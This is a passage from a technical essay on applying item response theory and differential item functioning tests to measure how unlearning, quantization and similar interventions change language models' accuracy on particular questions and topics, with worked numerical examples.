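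Probabilities could also show damage before any answer changes. If an intervention lowers that model's probability for the correct option from 0.6 to 0.5 and no other option overtakes it, accuracy stays at 100 percent but the log-odds fall by 0.41. The log-odds could also fall this much if the model became less confident without losing any knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge across languages, warns that any miscalibration in the model's probabilities carries over to scores of this kind.

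Using probabilities also has practical limits. Many commercial models do not provide their probabilities, and models that reason before answering have no simple probability for each option. Beta models can't handle probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 without an adjustment, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) points out. Takayama and Shimizu's method accepts both values because it models only the average.

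### Whose difficulty it is

An item's estimated difficulty is relative to the models in the table. A question about Portuguese law may be hard for models trained mostly on English and easy for models trained on Portuguese. This matters less if the models being tested resemble those used for calibration.

Many models are also closely related. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the roughly 4,500 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard derive from very few pre-trained ones. Takayama and Shimizu found signs of this. Among models with similar average probabilities on high school government and politics, those derived from Mistral mostly formed a separate band with higher estimated abilities, because they did better on the more discriminating items.

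Relatives tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so each adds less information than an unrelated model would. As a constructed example, suppose 4,500 models belong to 30 families of 150, and that answers to an item have a correlation of 0.2 within a family even at equal ability. They are then worth only

4,500 / (1 + 149 × 0.2) ≈ 146

independent models. Adding more members to the same 30 families could never raise this above 150.

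Similarity among models from the same family also makes calibration look more stable than it is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 models include 36 from Alibaba, and a random split puts some of them in each half. The 68 and 76 percent in the split-half test may therefore overstate how well the discriminations would hold for a new family. Holding out one developer's models at a time would be a stricter test.

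Human judgments are not a dependable substitute for difficulty estimated from models' answers. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty estimates with school grade, expert ratings, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak, and some changed sign between benchmarks. Answer length correlated positively with difficulty in MATH (0.56) but negatively in MMLU-Pro (−0.28). The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty in GSM8K (0.49) but hardly at all in MATH (−0.08).

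These measures are mostly indirect, however. A question's grade level doesn't measure the share of pupils who get it right, and difficulty measured from people's actual answers might agree better with difficulty for models. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) cites a study by Yunting Liu, Bhandari and Pardos in which difficulties estimated from the answers of a varied group of language models correlated highly with those estimated from people's answers. Still, Kordi and colleagues' results are another reason not to treat RippleBench's human experiment as evidence of how difficult questions are for models.

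### Estimating difficulty without the answers

Calibrating all 352,961 RippleBench questions on 100 models would take about 35 million answers. Predicting difficulty from the text of a question takes less computation. Brant and colleagues asked ten language models, released by mid-2025, to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared the ratings with official difficulties calibrated on students' answers.

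With each model's best prompt, the highest rank correlation was 0.37. All ten models rated the questions as too easy on average, OpenAI's o3 by about three points. Adding a constant to the ratings corrects this but doesn't improve the order. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a smaller typical error (1.19 points) than any of the models (1.40 at best).

A question's difficulty for Brazilian students can differ from its difficulty for language models, and newer models may predict either one better. For now, such ratings could help choose a varied set of questions to calibrate, but they are too inaccurate to correct a ripple curve.

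Another approach is to rate what answering each question requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that IRT estimates depend on the population tested, whereas its own scales do not. That would be an advantage because each new generation of models changes the population. But the difficulty of questions about isolated facts may depend largely on how often those facts appeared in the training text, which is hard to judge from the question. The ratings would still need to be checked against models' answers.

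### Is there one ability to measure?

Sühr and colleagues object that benchmarks may not measure the same thing in different models. They ask for measurement invariance, which amounts to the absence of DIF. Their example is MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on law would raise its average score without making it more intelligent in general, so we cannot assume that models fine-tuned on different data are comparable.

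Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks by arguing that model rankings often stay the same when researchers rebuild a test from scratch. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking, but reply that the rankings are stable only for models trained on the same data, and that accuracies can change a great deal even when rankings do not.

This objection applies less to side-effect studies than to leaderboards, because side-effect studies compare a model with an altered version of itself. If the original model knows an unusual amount of law and the intervention doesn't change that knowledge, both versions have the same advantage on legal questions, and it largely cancels when they are compared on the logit scale. The objection still applies to the difficulty estimates, which come from other models and may be wrong for this one.

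Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that "ability" has no meaning until the evaluator chooses a theory of what it is. Average accuracy and IRT imply different theories. In their tests of seven models, one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower IRT ability estimate on the task with easier questions. They also argue that these theories wrongly assume language models' errors are random, because rewording a question can change the answer systematically.

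They argue that benchmarks need theory even as practical tools for developers, because using a score at all commits the user to some view of which differences matter. They also think that a test's ability to predict performance in real use matters, but that it should complement a clear account of what the score means. In their results, accuracy and IRT generally ranked the models in the same order, so the choice between them may matter less for rankings than for the size of a difference, which is usually what a side-effect study needs to measure.

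A cognitive diagnostic model may suit unlearning better than IRT does. It represents capability as a list of skills, each either mastered or not. A language model that has every skill a question needs answers it correctly except for occasional slips, and one that lacks any of those skills can only guess. If unlearning removed virology as a single skill, accuracy on virology questions would fall to the guessing rate regardless of their difficulty. If unlearning lowered ability along a scale, the model would still answer most of the easiest questions correctly. Researchers could distinguish these cases by calibrating the difficulty of the target questions on unmodified models and comparing how much accuracy an unlearned model keeps at each level.

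## Testing whether particular questions became harder

Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) can show whether an intervention made particular questions harder for the changed models than their remaining ability predicts. They compare how two groups of similar ability answer each question. In a study of side effects, the unchanged models are the reference group, which is the standard of comparison, and the changed models are the focal group, which may be at a disadvantage. To match the models by ability, each test needs anchor items, which are questions whose difficulty the intervention did not change.

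### The Mantel–Haenszel test

The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts the models into bands by score, so that models in the same band have about the same ability. In each band k, we count the unchanged models that answer the question correctly (A_k) and incorrectly (B_k), and the changed models that answer it correctly (C_k) and incorrectly (D_k). If the band contains N_k models, the odds ratio over all bands is

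α = Σ(A_k D_k / N_k) / Σ(B_k C_k / N_k).

A value of 1 means no DIF, and a value above 1 means the question is harder for the changed models. Suppose 200 unchanged models and 200 models that have unlearned virology answer a question about allergies. We put the models in three bands by their scores on questions far from virology.

| Band | Unchanged, right (A) | Unchanged, wrong (B) | Changed, right (C) | Changed, wrong (D) | AD/N | BC/N |
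|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 20 | 24 | 56 | 9.33 | 4.00 |
| Middle | 56 | 24 | 40 | 40 | 14.00 | 6.00 |
| High | 72 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 4.80 | 2.13 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 96 | 104 | 28.13 | 12.13 |

The odds ratio is 28.13/12.13 = 2.32. Without the bands, it would be 3.08. It would be higher because more of the changed models are in the low band, which reflects a general loss of ability and not a problem with this question.

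ETS converts the odds ratio to its own scale, Δ = −2.35 ln α, which gives −1.98 here. By convention, DIF is negligible (category A) if the absolute value of Δ is below 1, moderate (B) if it is at least 1 but below 1.5, and large (C) if it is 1.5 or more. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates these limits into odds ratios of 1.53 and 1.89, or 0.43 and 0.64 logits. If unchanged models have a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly, changed models of equal ability have about a 39 percent chance at the first limit and a 35 percent chance at the second.

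To test whether chance could explain the result, we compare A_k with E_k, the number of correct answers we would expect from the unchanged models if both groups did equally well:

χ² = (|Σ(A_k − E_k)| − 0.5)² / ΣV_k

where

E_k = (A_k + B_k)(A_k + C_k) / N_k

V_k = (A_k + B_k)(C_k + D_k)(A_k + C_k)(B_k + D_k) / (N_k²(N_k − 1)).

In the example, the unchanged models gave 148 correct answers where we would expect 132. The statistic is 15.5²/19.0 = 12.6, and a value this large or larger would occur by chance about 4 times in 10,000.

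### Logistic regression

Because the Mantel–Haenszel test combines all the bands into one ratio, it can miss an intervention that makes a question harder for strong models and easier for weak ones. Logistic regression allows the effect to vary with ability. It models the log-odds of a correct answer as

β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

where θ is a measure of ability, such as the total score, and G is 0 for an unchanged model and 1 for a changed one. If β₃ is zero, the groups differ by the same number of logits, β₂, at every ability, which testers call uniform DIF. If β₃ is not zero, the gap depends on ability and the DIF is non-uniform. To test either term, we fit the model with and without it and check how much the fit improves.

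The distinction between uniform and non-uniform DIF could help show whether unlearning has removed a fact completely. If it has, every changed model would have to guess, so the chance of a correct answer would no longer depend on ability, which is non-uniform DIF. If the fact were only harder to recall, the DIF would be closer to uniform.

Guessing complicates this on multiple-choice questions. With four options, the same rise in difficulty changes the log-odds less for weak models than for strong ones, so ordinary logistic regression may indicate non-uniform DIF when the shift is uniform. Cichrová and colleagues also describe a version with a guessing floor, which avoids this error. Non-uniform DIF is also harder to detect. In their simulations of 100 to 10,000 respondents, logistic regression missed 47 percent of the items with non-uniform DIF, compared with 24 percent of those with uniform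 DIF.

### Likelihood-ratio and Wald tests

A total score is an imperfect measure of ability, especially when the test is short or its questions differ in discrimination. IRT tests estimate ability and item properties together. The likelihood-ratio test fits one model in which the items have the same difficulty in both groups and another in which the difficulties may differ. If ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the log-likelihoods of the two fits, the statistic is

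2(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

which we compare with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. The Wald test divides the difference between an item's two estimated difficulties by its standard error:

t = (b_ref − b_foc) / √(Var(b_ref) + Var(b_foc)).

*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024) applies a likelihood-ratio test and Wald tests to a mathematics exam that 729 students took in two successive sessions. Some of the 13 questions differed between the sessions. The likelihood-ratio statistic for the whole exam was 265, far above the critical value of 21.0, so at least some questions differed in difficulty between the sessions. Wald tests then identified three questions that were harder in the second session. We could test an intervention in the same order, first checking whether any questions changed in difficulty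 and then identifying which ones.

### SIBTEST for groups of questions on one topic

An intervention is more likely to damage a topic than a single question. SIBTEST, the simultaneous item bias test, can examine several related questions together as a bundle. It again sorts the models by their score on other questions. For each score k, it subtracts the changed models' average score on the bundle, Ȳ₁ₖ, from the unchanged models' average, Ȳ₀ₖ, and then averages the differences:

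β = Σ π_k (Ȳ₀ₖ − Ȳ₁ₖ)

where π_k is the share of models with score k. A correction adjusts for the fact that two groups with the same score can still differ somewhat in ability.

The theory behind SIBTEST suits unlearning well. *Examination of Gender-Related Differential Item Functioning Through Poly-BW Indices* explains that the theory attributes DIF to a second ability that the test was not meant to measure and in which the groups differ. For a question about allergies, this second ability could be knowledge of the immune system that a model lost along with its knowledge of virology.

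According to *Validation of a mobility item bank for older patients in primary care*, a bundle's β is the sum of the β values of its questions. Small effects in the same direction therefore add up. Suppose each of five allergy questions has a β of 0.06. Each is below 0.085, the limit Cichrová and colleagues propose for negligible DIF, but together they lower the changed models' score on the five questions by 0.3 of a correct answer. Effects in opposite directions cancel, so a bundle with a β of zero may still contain questions that became harder.

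SIBTEST measures the loss in correct answers rather than in logits, so its result depends on how difficult the questions were, just as a fall in accuracy does. Logistic regression or an IRT test is therefore better for comparing damage between an easy topic and a hard one.

### Many questions and small effects

If we tested all 352,961 RippleBench questions at the usual 5 percent level, we would expect about 17,600 false alarms even if the intervention had done nothing. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report on school tests from the testing organisation ACT, likewise notes that when only about 5 percent of items are flagged, many of the flags may be false. A stricter threshold removes some false flags but also misses more real DIF.

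In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) show how much the threshold can matter for language models. They used the Mantel–Haenszel test to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 items from HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. When they judged each item separately, 94 showed DIF, compared with about 20 expected by chance. They then simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and recorded the largest statistic in each. Only 13 items in the real data exceeded the 95th percentile of these maxima, a family-wise threshold that limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5 percent.

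A less strict method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. With m items, we sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its position in the list. We then flag every item up to and including that one. This method is more useful for mapping where damage occurred, because a few false alarms matter less for that purpose. A family-wise threshold is better for claiming that an intervention made one particular question harder.

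The choice of ability score also affected Stewart and colleagues' results. HarmBench contains direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios, and requests for copyrighted text. When they matched the models separately on each type, only one item still showed DIF at the family-wise threshold. The original flags may have appeared because the overall score mixed several tendencies, but they warn that the narrower scores could also have hidden real differences between the developers. Similarly, if a study of unlearning matched the original and changed models on their virology scores, lost virology knowledge would count as lower ability and most of the DIF would disappear.

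Statistical significance also depends on the number of test-takers. If we keep the proportions in the invented table but use 50 models per group instead of 200, the odds ratio is still 2.32, but the chi-squared statistic falls to 2.5. A value at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. With very large groups, even negligible differences can be statistically significant. Cichrová and colleagues analysed how 180,553 adolescents reported eight health complaints, and found significant DIF between 11- and 15-year-olds in most of them. For some, such as feeling low, the effect was negligible by every measure. The difference was larger for difficulty sleeping. At an average total score, the 11-year-olds had a 70 percent chance of reporting it and the 15-year-olds nearly 83 percent.

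Checking effect size protects us from trivial findings in large samples but not from noise in small ones. In the same researchers' simulations with 200 respondents or fewer, about 5 percent of the items without DIF were significant, and most of these false positives appeared to have large effects. In a small group, only a large estimated effect can be significant, so its size is not evidence that the effect is real.

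The ETS categories also come from educational testing, which usually aims to find a few unfair questions, whereas a side effect may consist of many small shifts. If every allergy question became harder by 0.4 logits, each shift would be classed as negligible, but the model's accuracy on questions it had a 70 percent chance of answering correctly would fall to 61 percent. It is better to report the shift in logits, with its uncertainty, for each topic as well as for each question.

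### A demonstration across languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied DIF analysis to many more models. They gave 102 models the 250 school mathematics problems of MGSM in eleven languages, and gave 103 models the 400 questions of Global MMLU in seven. They compared each language version of a test with the English version as the reference group, so the same models were in both groups.

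They used the one-parameter model to estimate the difficulty of every question separately in each language. To align each language with English, they used as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. They then tested whether the remaining questions had become harder or easier, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 0.05.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
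|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 103 |
| Tested questions with DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range between languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of the shift, all tested questions | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. Even in these languages, some questions did not shift significantly, so Dhar and colleagues conclude that translation affects particular questions and not just a language's overall difficulty.

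These percentages probably overstate how common DIF was in the full tests, because the researchers used the most stable questions as anchors and did not test them. If none of the 63 MGSM anchors had DIF, the rate over all 250 problems would be about 36 percent. Choosing anchors from the same data also makes the significance tests less reliable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that such procedures do not generally guarantee valid p-values.

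The average shifts also include noise, because every shift is counted as positive and random errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose 103 equally able models independently answer a question that is equally difficult in two languages. If half of them answer correctly in each language, the estimated shift would still average about 0.2 logits in size. If 97 percent do, it would average about 0.65 logits. Noise may partly explain why Global MMLU had a larger average shift than MGSM but fewer questions with significant DIF.

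When the groups are model versions instead of languages, the text of each question stays the same, so a poor translation can't cause DIF. If the testing conditions are also identical, DIF must come from a change in what the model knows or how it answers. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing questions with DIF, but a side-effect study should keep them, because they may reveal the damage the study is meant to detect.

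Translation can make a question harder or easier, whereas unlearning should mostly make questions harder and affect related questions together. This favours testing related questions in bundles, but it also makes unaffected questions more difficult to find.

Many interventions probably cause smaller shifts than translation does. The drops for 4-bit quantization, estimated earlier from Kübler and colleagues' counts, were between 0.07 and 0.54 logits. If each group has 100 independent models and half of them answer a question correctly, the standard error of that question's shift is about 0.28 logits. A study of that size could reliably detect a shift of 0.8 logits on a single question, but not a shift of 0.3.

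### One model on each side

Most side-effect studies test far fewer than 100 models, often just an original and one changed version. With two models, the Mantel–Haenszel test has only two answers to each question. If the original model is right and the changed one is wrong, the odds ratio is infinite when both are in the same band and undefined when they are not. An infinite ratio could mean that the changed model has lost the fact or that it got the question wrong by chance. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) gives the need for many respondents as one reason researchers had not yet used psychometric models to examine benchmarks.

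There are several ways to collect more data, and they support different conclusions.

| What the researcher repeats | What the result applies to |
|---|---|
| The intervention, with different random seeds | This method on this base model |
| Different unlearning methods on one base model | Similar methods on this base model |
| One method on several base models | This method on similar base models |
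| The same question, with randomly sampled answers | This pair of models on this question and wording |
| Different questions on one topic | This pair of models on similar questions about the topic |

Collecting repeated answers is the least resource-intensive way to study a single question. Suppose the original model answers it correctly 40 times out of 50 and the changed model 25 times out of 50. The log-odds fall by 1.39, with a standard error of 0.45. If unaffected questions show a general loss of 0.4 logits, the remaining 0.99 is evidence of DIF. Song and Zheng's two pairs of problems whose order reversed after pruning are an example of DIF found from many answers by one model before and after the change.

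Asking the same question 50 times requires some randomness in the answers, because a model that always gives its most probable answer will repeat it every time. For multiple-choice questions, we can read the probability of each option directly if the model provides it. Neither approach shows whether another model would lose the same fact, or whether this one would recover it if we reworded the question.

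Even with one answer per question, we can pool the questions on a topic, estimate the loss from the ratio of lost to gained answers, and compare it with the loss elsewhere. Suppose that 60 answers on allergies change from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, while on unrelated topics 300 change from right to wrong and 200 from wrong to right. The estimated drops are ln(60/20) = 1.10 and ln(300/200) = 0.41 logits. The difference is 0.69, with a standard error of 0.27, so the model seems to have lost more on allergies than its general decline explains. The earlier cautions about guessing and answers generated without randomness still apply. This method also can't identify which allergy questions became harder, and it needs more than the five questions RippleBench has on each article, so we would have to combine related articles.

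Creating many variants of one base model looks like an easy way to fill the focal group. With eight unlearning methods and eight checkpoints of each, Rinberg and colleagues had 64 changed versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct. But all of them started from the same weights. If the original model barely knew a fact, almost any change might remove it, and most of the variants would then fail the same question for the same reason. A Mantel–Haenszel test would count these as separate failures and report a highly significant result. If answers had a correlation of 0.5 between variants of equal ability, the 64 variants would provide only as much information as

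64 / (1 + 63 × 0.5) ≈ 2

independent models. The reference group would still contain just one model, however many variants we made. Even models that a developer trained separately may be related. Stewart and colleagues note that models from one developer share training pipelines, which may have inflated the DIF they found between OpenAI and Anthropic.

To learn what an unlearning method does in general, we need to apply it to several base models, preferably from different developers, and treat each original model and its changed version as one pair. After subtracting each pair's general loss, we can count how many pairs have a remaining loss above zero on a particular question or topic. If there is no DIF, each pair's remaining loss is equally likely to be above or below zero. With n pairs, the probability that all of them fall on the same side is 2/2ⁿ. Rinberg and colleagues tested ELM on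 four model families. With four pairs, this probability is 0.125, so even if all four fell on the same side, the result would not be significant at the 5 percent level.

With a family-wise threshold, nine pairs that all agree would be enough to establish an effect on one of ten topics, and fourteen on one of 400 questions. Extra seeds and repeated answers make each pair's estimate more precise but do not add pairs.

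## Choosing the questions assumed to be unaffected

The Rasch model shows why DIF tests need anchor items. Suppose an intervention changes a model's ability to θ′ and also changes the log-odds of a correct answer to question j by an item effect e_j, which is negative if the question became harder. The new log-odds are

θ′ − b_j + e_j = (θ′ + c) − b_j + (e_j − c)

for any number c. We can add a constant to the ability and subtract it from every item effect without changing a single prediction. Testing more models doesn't help, because every choice of c fits their answers equally well.

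Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, with at least three questions and large groups, this shift is the only ambiguity in their model, so one correct anchor removes it. If the questions differ in discrimination, we subtract a_j c rather than c from each effect. If the intervention can also change the discriminations, both the unit and the zero point of the scale become ambiguous.

### A wrong anchor in a test of five questions

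Wallin and Huang give an example with five Rasch items, whose effects in one group are (0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). The last two items are easier for that group than its ability predicts, and the other three are unaffected. An analyst who wrongly picks the fifth item as the anchor forces its effect to zero by setting c = 0.8. This raises the group's estimated average ability by 0.8 and lowers every effect by the same amount, to (−0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0). The first three items now look harder for the group, and the fifth looks unaffected.

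The signs would be reversed in a test of unlearning. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of correctly answering each of five questions, three on history, one on allergies and one on vaccines. Unlearning virology does not affect the history questions, but it lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6 on allergies and 0.8 on vaccines, which reduces the chances to 35 and 31 percent. If we anchor on history, we conclude that ability has not changed and find both side effects. If we anchor on vaccines, we conclude that ability has fallen by 0.8 logits and that the history questions have become 0.8 logits easier.

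Both accounts predict the same five percentages. We reject the second because unlearning virology is unlikely to make a model better at history, but we base that judgment on what we know about the intervention, not on the model's answers.

Sometimes two choices of anchor items are both plausible. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) describes an invented three-item arithmetic test for pupils at the end of primary school and the start of secondary school. Two items have the same difficulty relative to each other in both groups, but the difficulty of the third, a subtraction item, relative to those two differs between the groups. An analyst could anchor on the first two items because they are the majority, or on the subtraction item because curriculum experts expect both groups to find it easy. The two analyses fit the data equally well. With a pass mark set on the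 primary pupils' scale, half of the secondary pupils pass under the first analysis and about 10 percent under the second.

### Naming anchors in advance

The most direct solution is to choose anchors for reasons that don't depend on the results. In the mathematics exam that Zeileis analysed, anchoring on the first question made almost all the others seem to differ between the two sessions, while anchoring on the tenth left only three that differed substantially. Zeileis preferred the tenth because both sessions had the same exercise there, a system of three linear equations in which only the coefficients varied.

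Rinberg and colleagues found that unlearning virology also caused losses on distant topics, so questions on those topics, though the natural choice, may not be safe anchors. A steady average on a broad test doesn't prove that its questions are safe anchors either, since earlier evaluations of the same eight methods had reported only minimal losses on MMLU. If we use distant questions as anchors and they lost 0.4 logits, we count that loss as general and subtract it from the damage on every other topic.

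A short list of anchors is easier to justify but gives a less precise estimate of the general loss. If 30 anchor answers change from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the estimate has a standard error of 0.29 logits. With ten times as many changes in each direction, the standard error would be 0.09. Any error in this estimate carries over to all the item effects.

### Choosing anchors from the answers

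When analysts can't identify unaffected questions in advance, they often look for them in the data. Iterative purification tests each question against all the others, removes those that seem affected, and repeats the tests with the remaining questions as anchors until the set of anchors stops changing. The procedure is circular because it uses the anchors to estimate the effect on each question, then uses those estimates to choose the anchors.

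Comparing each question with the average of the others can still work when few questions are affected. In the unlearning example, comparing each question with the other four gives an effect of +0.35 for each history question, −0.40 for allergies and −0.65 for vaccines. Suppose we remove any question whose effect is larger than 0.5 in either direction, then recalculate the effects for the rest. We remove vaccines first. The effect for allergies is then −0.6, so we remove that question too, and the history questions remain.

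Suppose unlearning lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.7 on three of the five questions and didn't affect the other two. Compared with the average of the other four, each unaffected question would seem 0.53 logits easier and each damaged one 0.35 logits harder. We would remove the two unaffected questions, find that the three damaged ones had all shifted by the same amount, and wrongly keep those three as anchors.

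The simulations in *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) included a simple method that tests each item once against all the others and keeps the four with the smallest differences as anchors. When 40 percent of the items favoured the same group, the method wrongly flagged up to 25 percent of the unaffected items, compared with a target of 5 percent. The error rate rose with the number of test-takers. The method relies on effects in opposite directions cancelling out, which is unlikely after unlearning because most of the affected questions should become harder.

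Newer procedures select anchors more carefully. For example, the one in *Anchor Detection Strategy in Moderated Non-Linear Factor Analysis for Differential Item Functioning* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2025) flags suspicious items with BIC and a related criterion, then identifies anchors with AIC. But any method that selects anchors and tests for DIF on the same answers can select questions that looked stable only by chance, as may have happened in the cross-language study. A researcher could reduce this risk by choosing anchors using some pairs of original and changed models and testing for DIF using others, though a question on which performance fell as much as on most others would still look unaffected in both sets.

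### The median rule and robust scaling

Instead of searching for individual anchors, we can choose the constant c directly. The median rule picks the value that minimises

Σ|e_j − c|

over all the questions. With the effects (0, 0, 0, −0.6, −0.8), the sum is 1.4 at c = 0 and 2.6 at c = −0.8. The minimum is at the median, which is 0 here, so the rule recovers the correct account. It depends on sparsity, the assumption that most questions are unaffected.

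Chen and colleagues show that the rule is sure to find the right zero point if more than half the questions are unaffected and all the questions discriminate equally. If the highest discrimination is ρ times the lowest, the unaffected share must exceed ρ/(1 + ρ) to guarantee this, which is two-thirds for ρ = 2. For the roughly tenfold range that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in safety benchmarks, the threshold would be about 91 percent. The rule can succeed with a smaller share, especially if the effects go in both directions, but the effects of unlearning damage probably go in only one.

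Their method also accounts for the uncertainty from using the data to choose c. It repeats the choice on thousands of simulated versions of the estimates and calculates confidence intervals and p-values from the spread of the results. These are valid without known anchors if the sparsity assumption holds.

Robust scaling treats affected questions as outliers, an approach that Halpin (2022), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, developed to avoid naming anchors in advance. Each question gives its own estimate of the difference in ability between the groups, and the unaffected questions should agree. In *Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (2024), Halpin starts from a provisional value and gives each question a weight proportional to

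(1 − (u/k)²)²

where u is the distance between the question's estimate and the provisional value. Questions further away than k get no weight. The weighted average becomes the new provisional value, and the calculation repeats until it settles.

The result can depend on the starting point. In the unlearning example with k = 0.5, starting at 0 gives no weight to the allergy and vaccine questions, so the estimate stays at 0. Starting at −0.7 gives no weight to the history questions, so the estimate stays at −0.7. Halpin therefore recommends trying several starting points and comparing the solutions. Here the better solution is 0, on which three questions agree exactly.

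With enough data, this method finds the most common estimate. If all the affected questions shift by the same amount, it gives the right answer as long as fewer than half of the questions are affected. If they all shift by different amounts, two unaffected questions are enough in principle. Unlearning is probably closer to the first, harder case, because related questions are likely to lose similar amounts. The estimates also need standard errors much smaller than the differences between questions. A side-effect study that compares one model with one other could reach that precision only for whole topics.

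Halpin also compares the robust estimate with the plain average over all questions. In the example, the robust estimate is 0 and the plain average is −0.28, so ignoring the uneven damage would make the general loss look 0.28 logits too large. A researcher can make this comparison before testing any question separately.

### When most of the test is damaged

Strobl and colleagues also simulated a test in which 60 percent of the items shifted by the same amount in favour of one group. Most of the methods treated this majority as unaffected and flagged the other 40 percent. The researchers argue that the opposite interpretation is equally valid, because each set of items is internally consistent. A developer who wants to know what unlearning damaged still has to choose which set to treat as unaffected.

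Suppose we compare a model before and after it unlearns virology. Its log-odds fall by 0.4 on geography, law and history, by 1.0 on allergies, 1.1 on immunology and 1.2 on vaccines, and not at all on arithmetic. We measure these total losses directly, and the choice of zero point only affects how much of each loss we call general.

| Zero point | General loss | Extra loss, allergies | Extra loss, history | Extra loss, arithmetic |
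|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven topics | 0.64 | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.64 |
| Median of the seven topics | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Geography, law and history as anchors | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Median after adding two biology topics that each lost 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Arithmetic as a control | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

In the fourth row, the side effect on allergies disappears even though the model is the same as in the second row. Adding biology topics moved the median, so "general ability" now mostly means biology. RippleBench could easily have this problem because it is built from the neighbours of biology topics.

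Attributing widespread damage to general ability is correct when the damage affects all skills, as when quantization weakens a model evenly. The median rule hides harm when most questions share a loss that did not affect other skills, or when a researcher reports only the item effects. A general loss is also a side effect, so a study should report it alongside the item effects.

A control skill that the intervention did not affect helps to tell these cases apart. We should have some independent reason to think the skill was unaffected, and its questions should have the same format as the rest of the test. In the example, arithmetic did not get worse, so the loss of 0.4 logits on history is not part of a general decline in the model. The median rule did not detect this loss.

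If arithmetic had also fallen by 0.4, the loss could be general, or unlearning could have damaged arithmetic in particular. Giving another copy of the original model the same amount of further training on neutral text would show how much of the loss comes from the extra training alone.

### Comparing questions in pairs

In every row of the table, allergies lost 0.6 logits more than history. This difference is constant because changing the zero point moves both effects by the same amount. *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (Bechger and Maris, 2014) therefore defines DIF by the relative difficulty of two items, which can be determined from the answers without an anchor.

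A ripple curve plots the loss in logits against topic distance. The choice of anchor moves the whole curve up or down but doesn't change its shape, so we can say that damage falls by 0.6 logits between allergies and history without deciding how much of the damage is general. If the questions differ in discrimination, we first have to divide each question's loss by its discrimination.

Comparing all the pairs can also reveal groups of questions that changed together. Bechger and colleagues compared 424 twelve-year-olds who took 15 items of an intelligence test on a computer with 572 who took them on paper. The items looked the same in both versions, but about 22 percent of the entries in the table of pairs differed significantly at the 5 percent level, and the items seemed to form three clusters. After unlearning, similar clusters could show which areas of knowledge a model lost together,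 even if nobody had grouped the questions beforehand.

Comparing two questions does not show which one changed. If a question about allergies became 0.6 logits harder relative to one about history, the model may have lost knowledge of allergies, gained knowledge of history, or both. No change in relative difficulty does not show that the questions were unaffected, because both may have become harder by the same amount.

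If we assume that no topic became easier apart from the change in general ability, the general loss cannot exceed the smallest total loss on any topic. In the example that limit is 0, because arithmetic lost nothing, but without arithmetic it would be 0.4. With real data, random error would tend to make the smallest loss look too small, so we would need a precise estimate for each topic.

Wallin and Huang describe widespread DIF in one direction as an unsolved problem for methods without anchors, and advise researchers to report when plausible assumptions lead to different conclusions. In the example, the extra loss on allergies could be anywhere from 0 to 1.0 logits, depending on the zero point. The finding that allergies lost 0.6 logits more than history is much safer to publish because it doesn't depend on the zero point.

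## Estimating distance, difficulty and damage together

A comparison of allergies with history involves only two topics, but a ripple curve covers tens of thousands. Its questions can differ in difficulty, authorship and distance from the target. A regression can estimate the effects of all three together if it uses individual answers instead of average scores. Researchers who run randomized trials in education and medicine already use such a regression, the explanatory item response model, to find out whether a treatment affects some test questions or symptoms more than others.

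### A separate effect for every item

Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, fitted the model to 75 datasets from 48 trials, with 5.8 million answers in all. In a simple form, the log-odds that person j answers item i correctly are

θ_j + b_i + T_j(β + ζ_i)

where θ_j is the person's ability without the treatment, and T_j is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for everyone else. The sign of b_i is the reverse of the one used so far. It stands for easiness, so a higher value means more correct answers. The treatment changes the log-odds by β on the average item, and ζ_i is the difference between its effect on item i and that average. A nonzero ζ_i is uniform DIF caused by the treatment.

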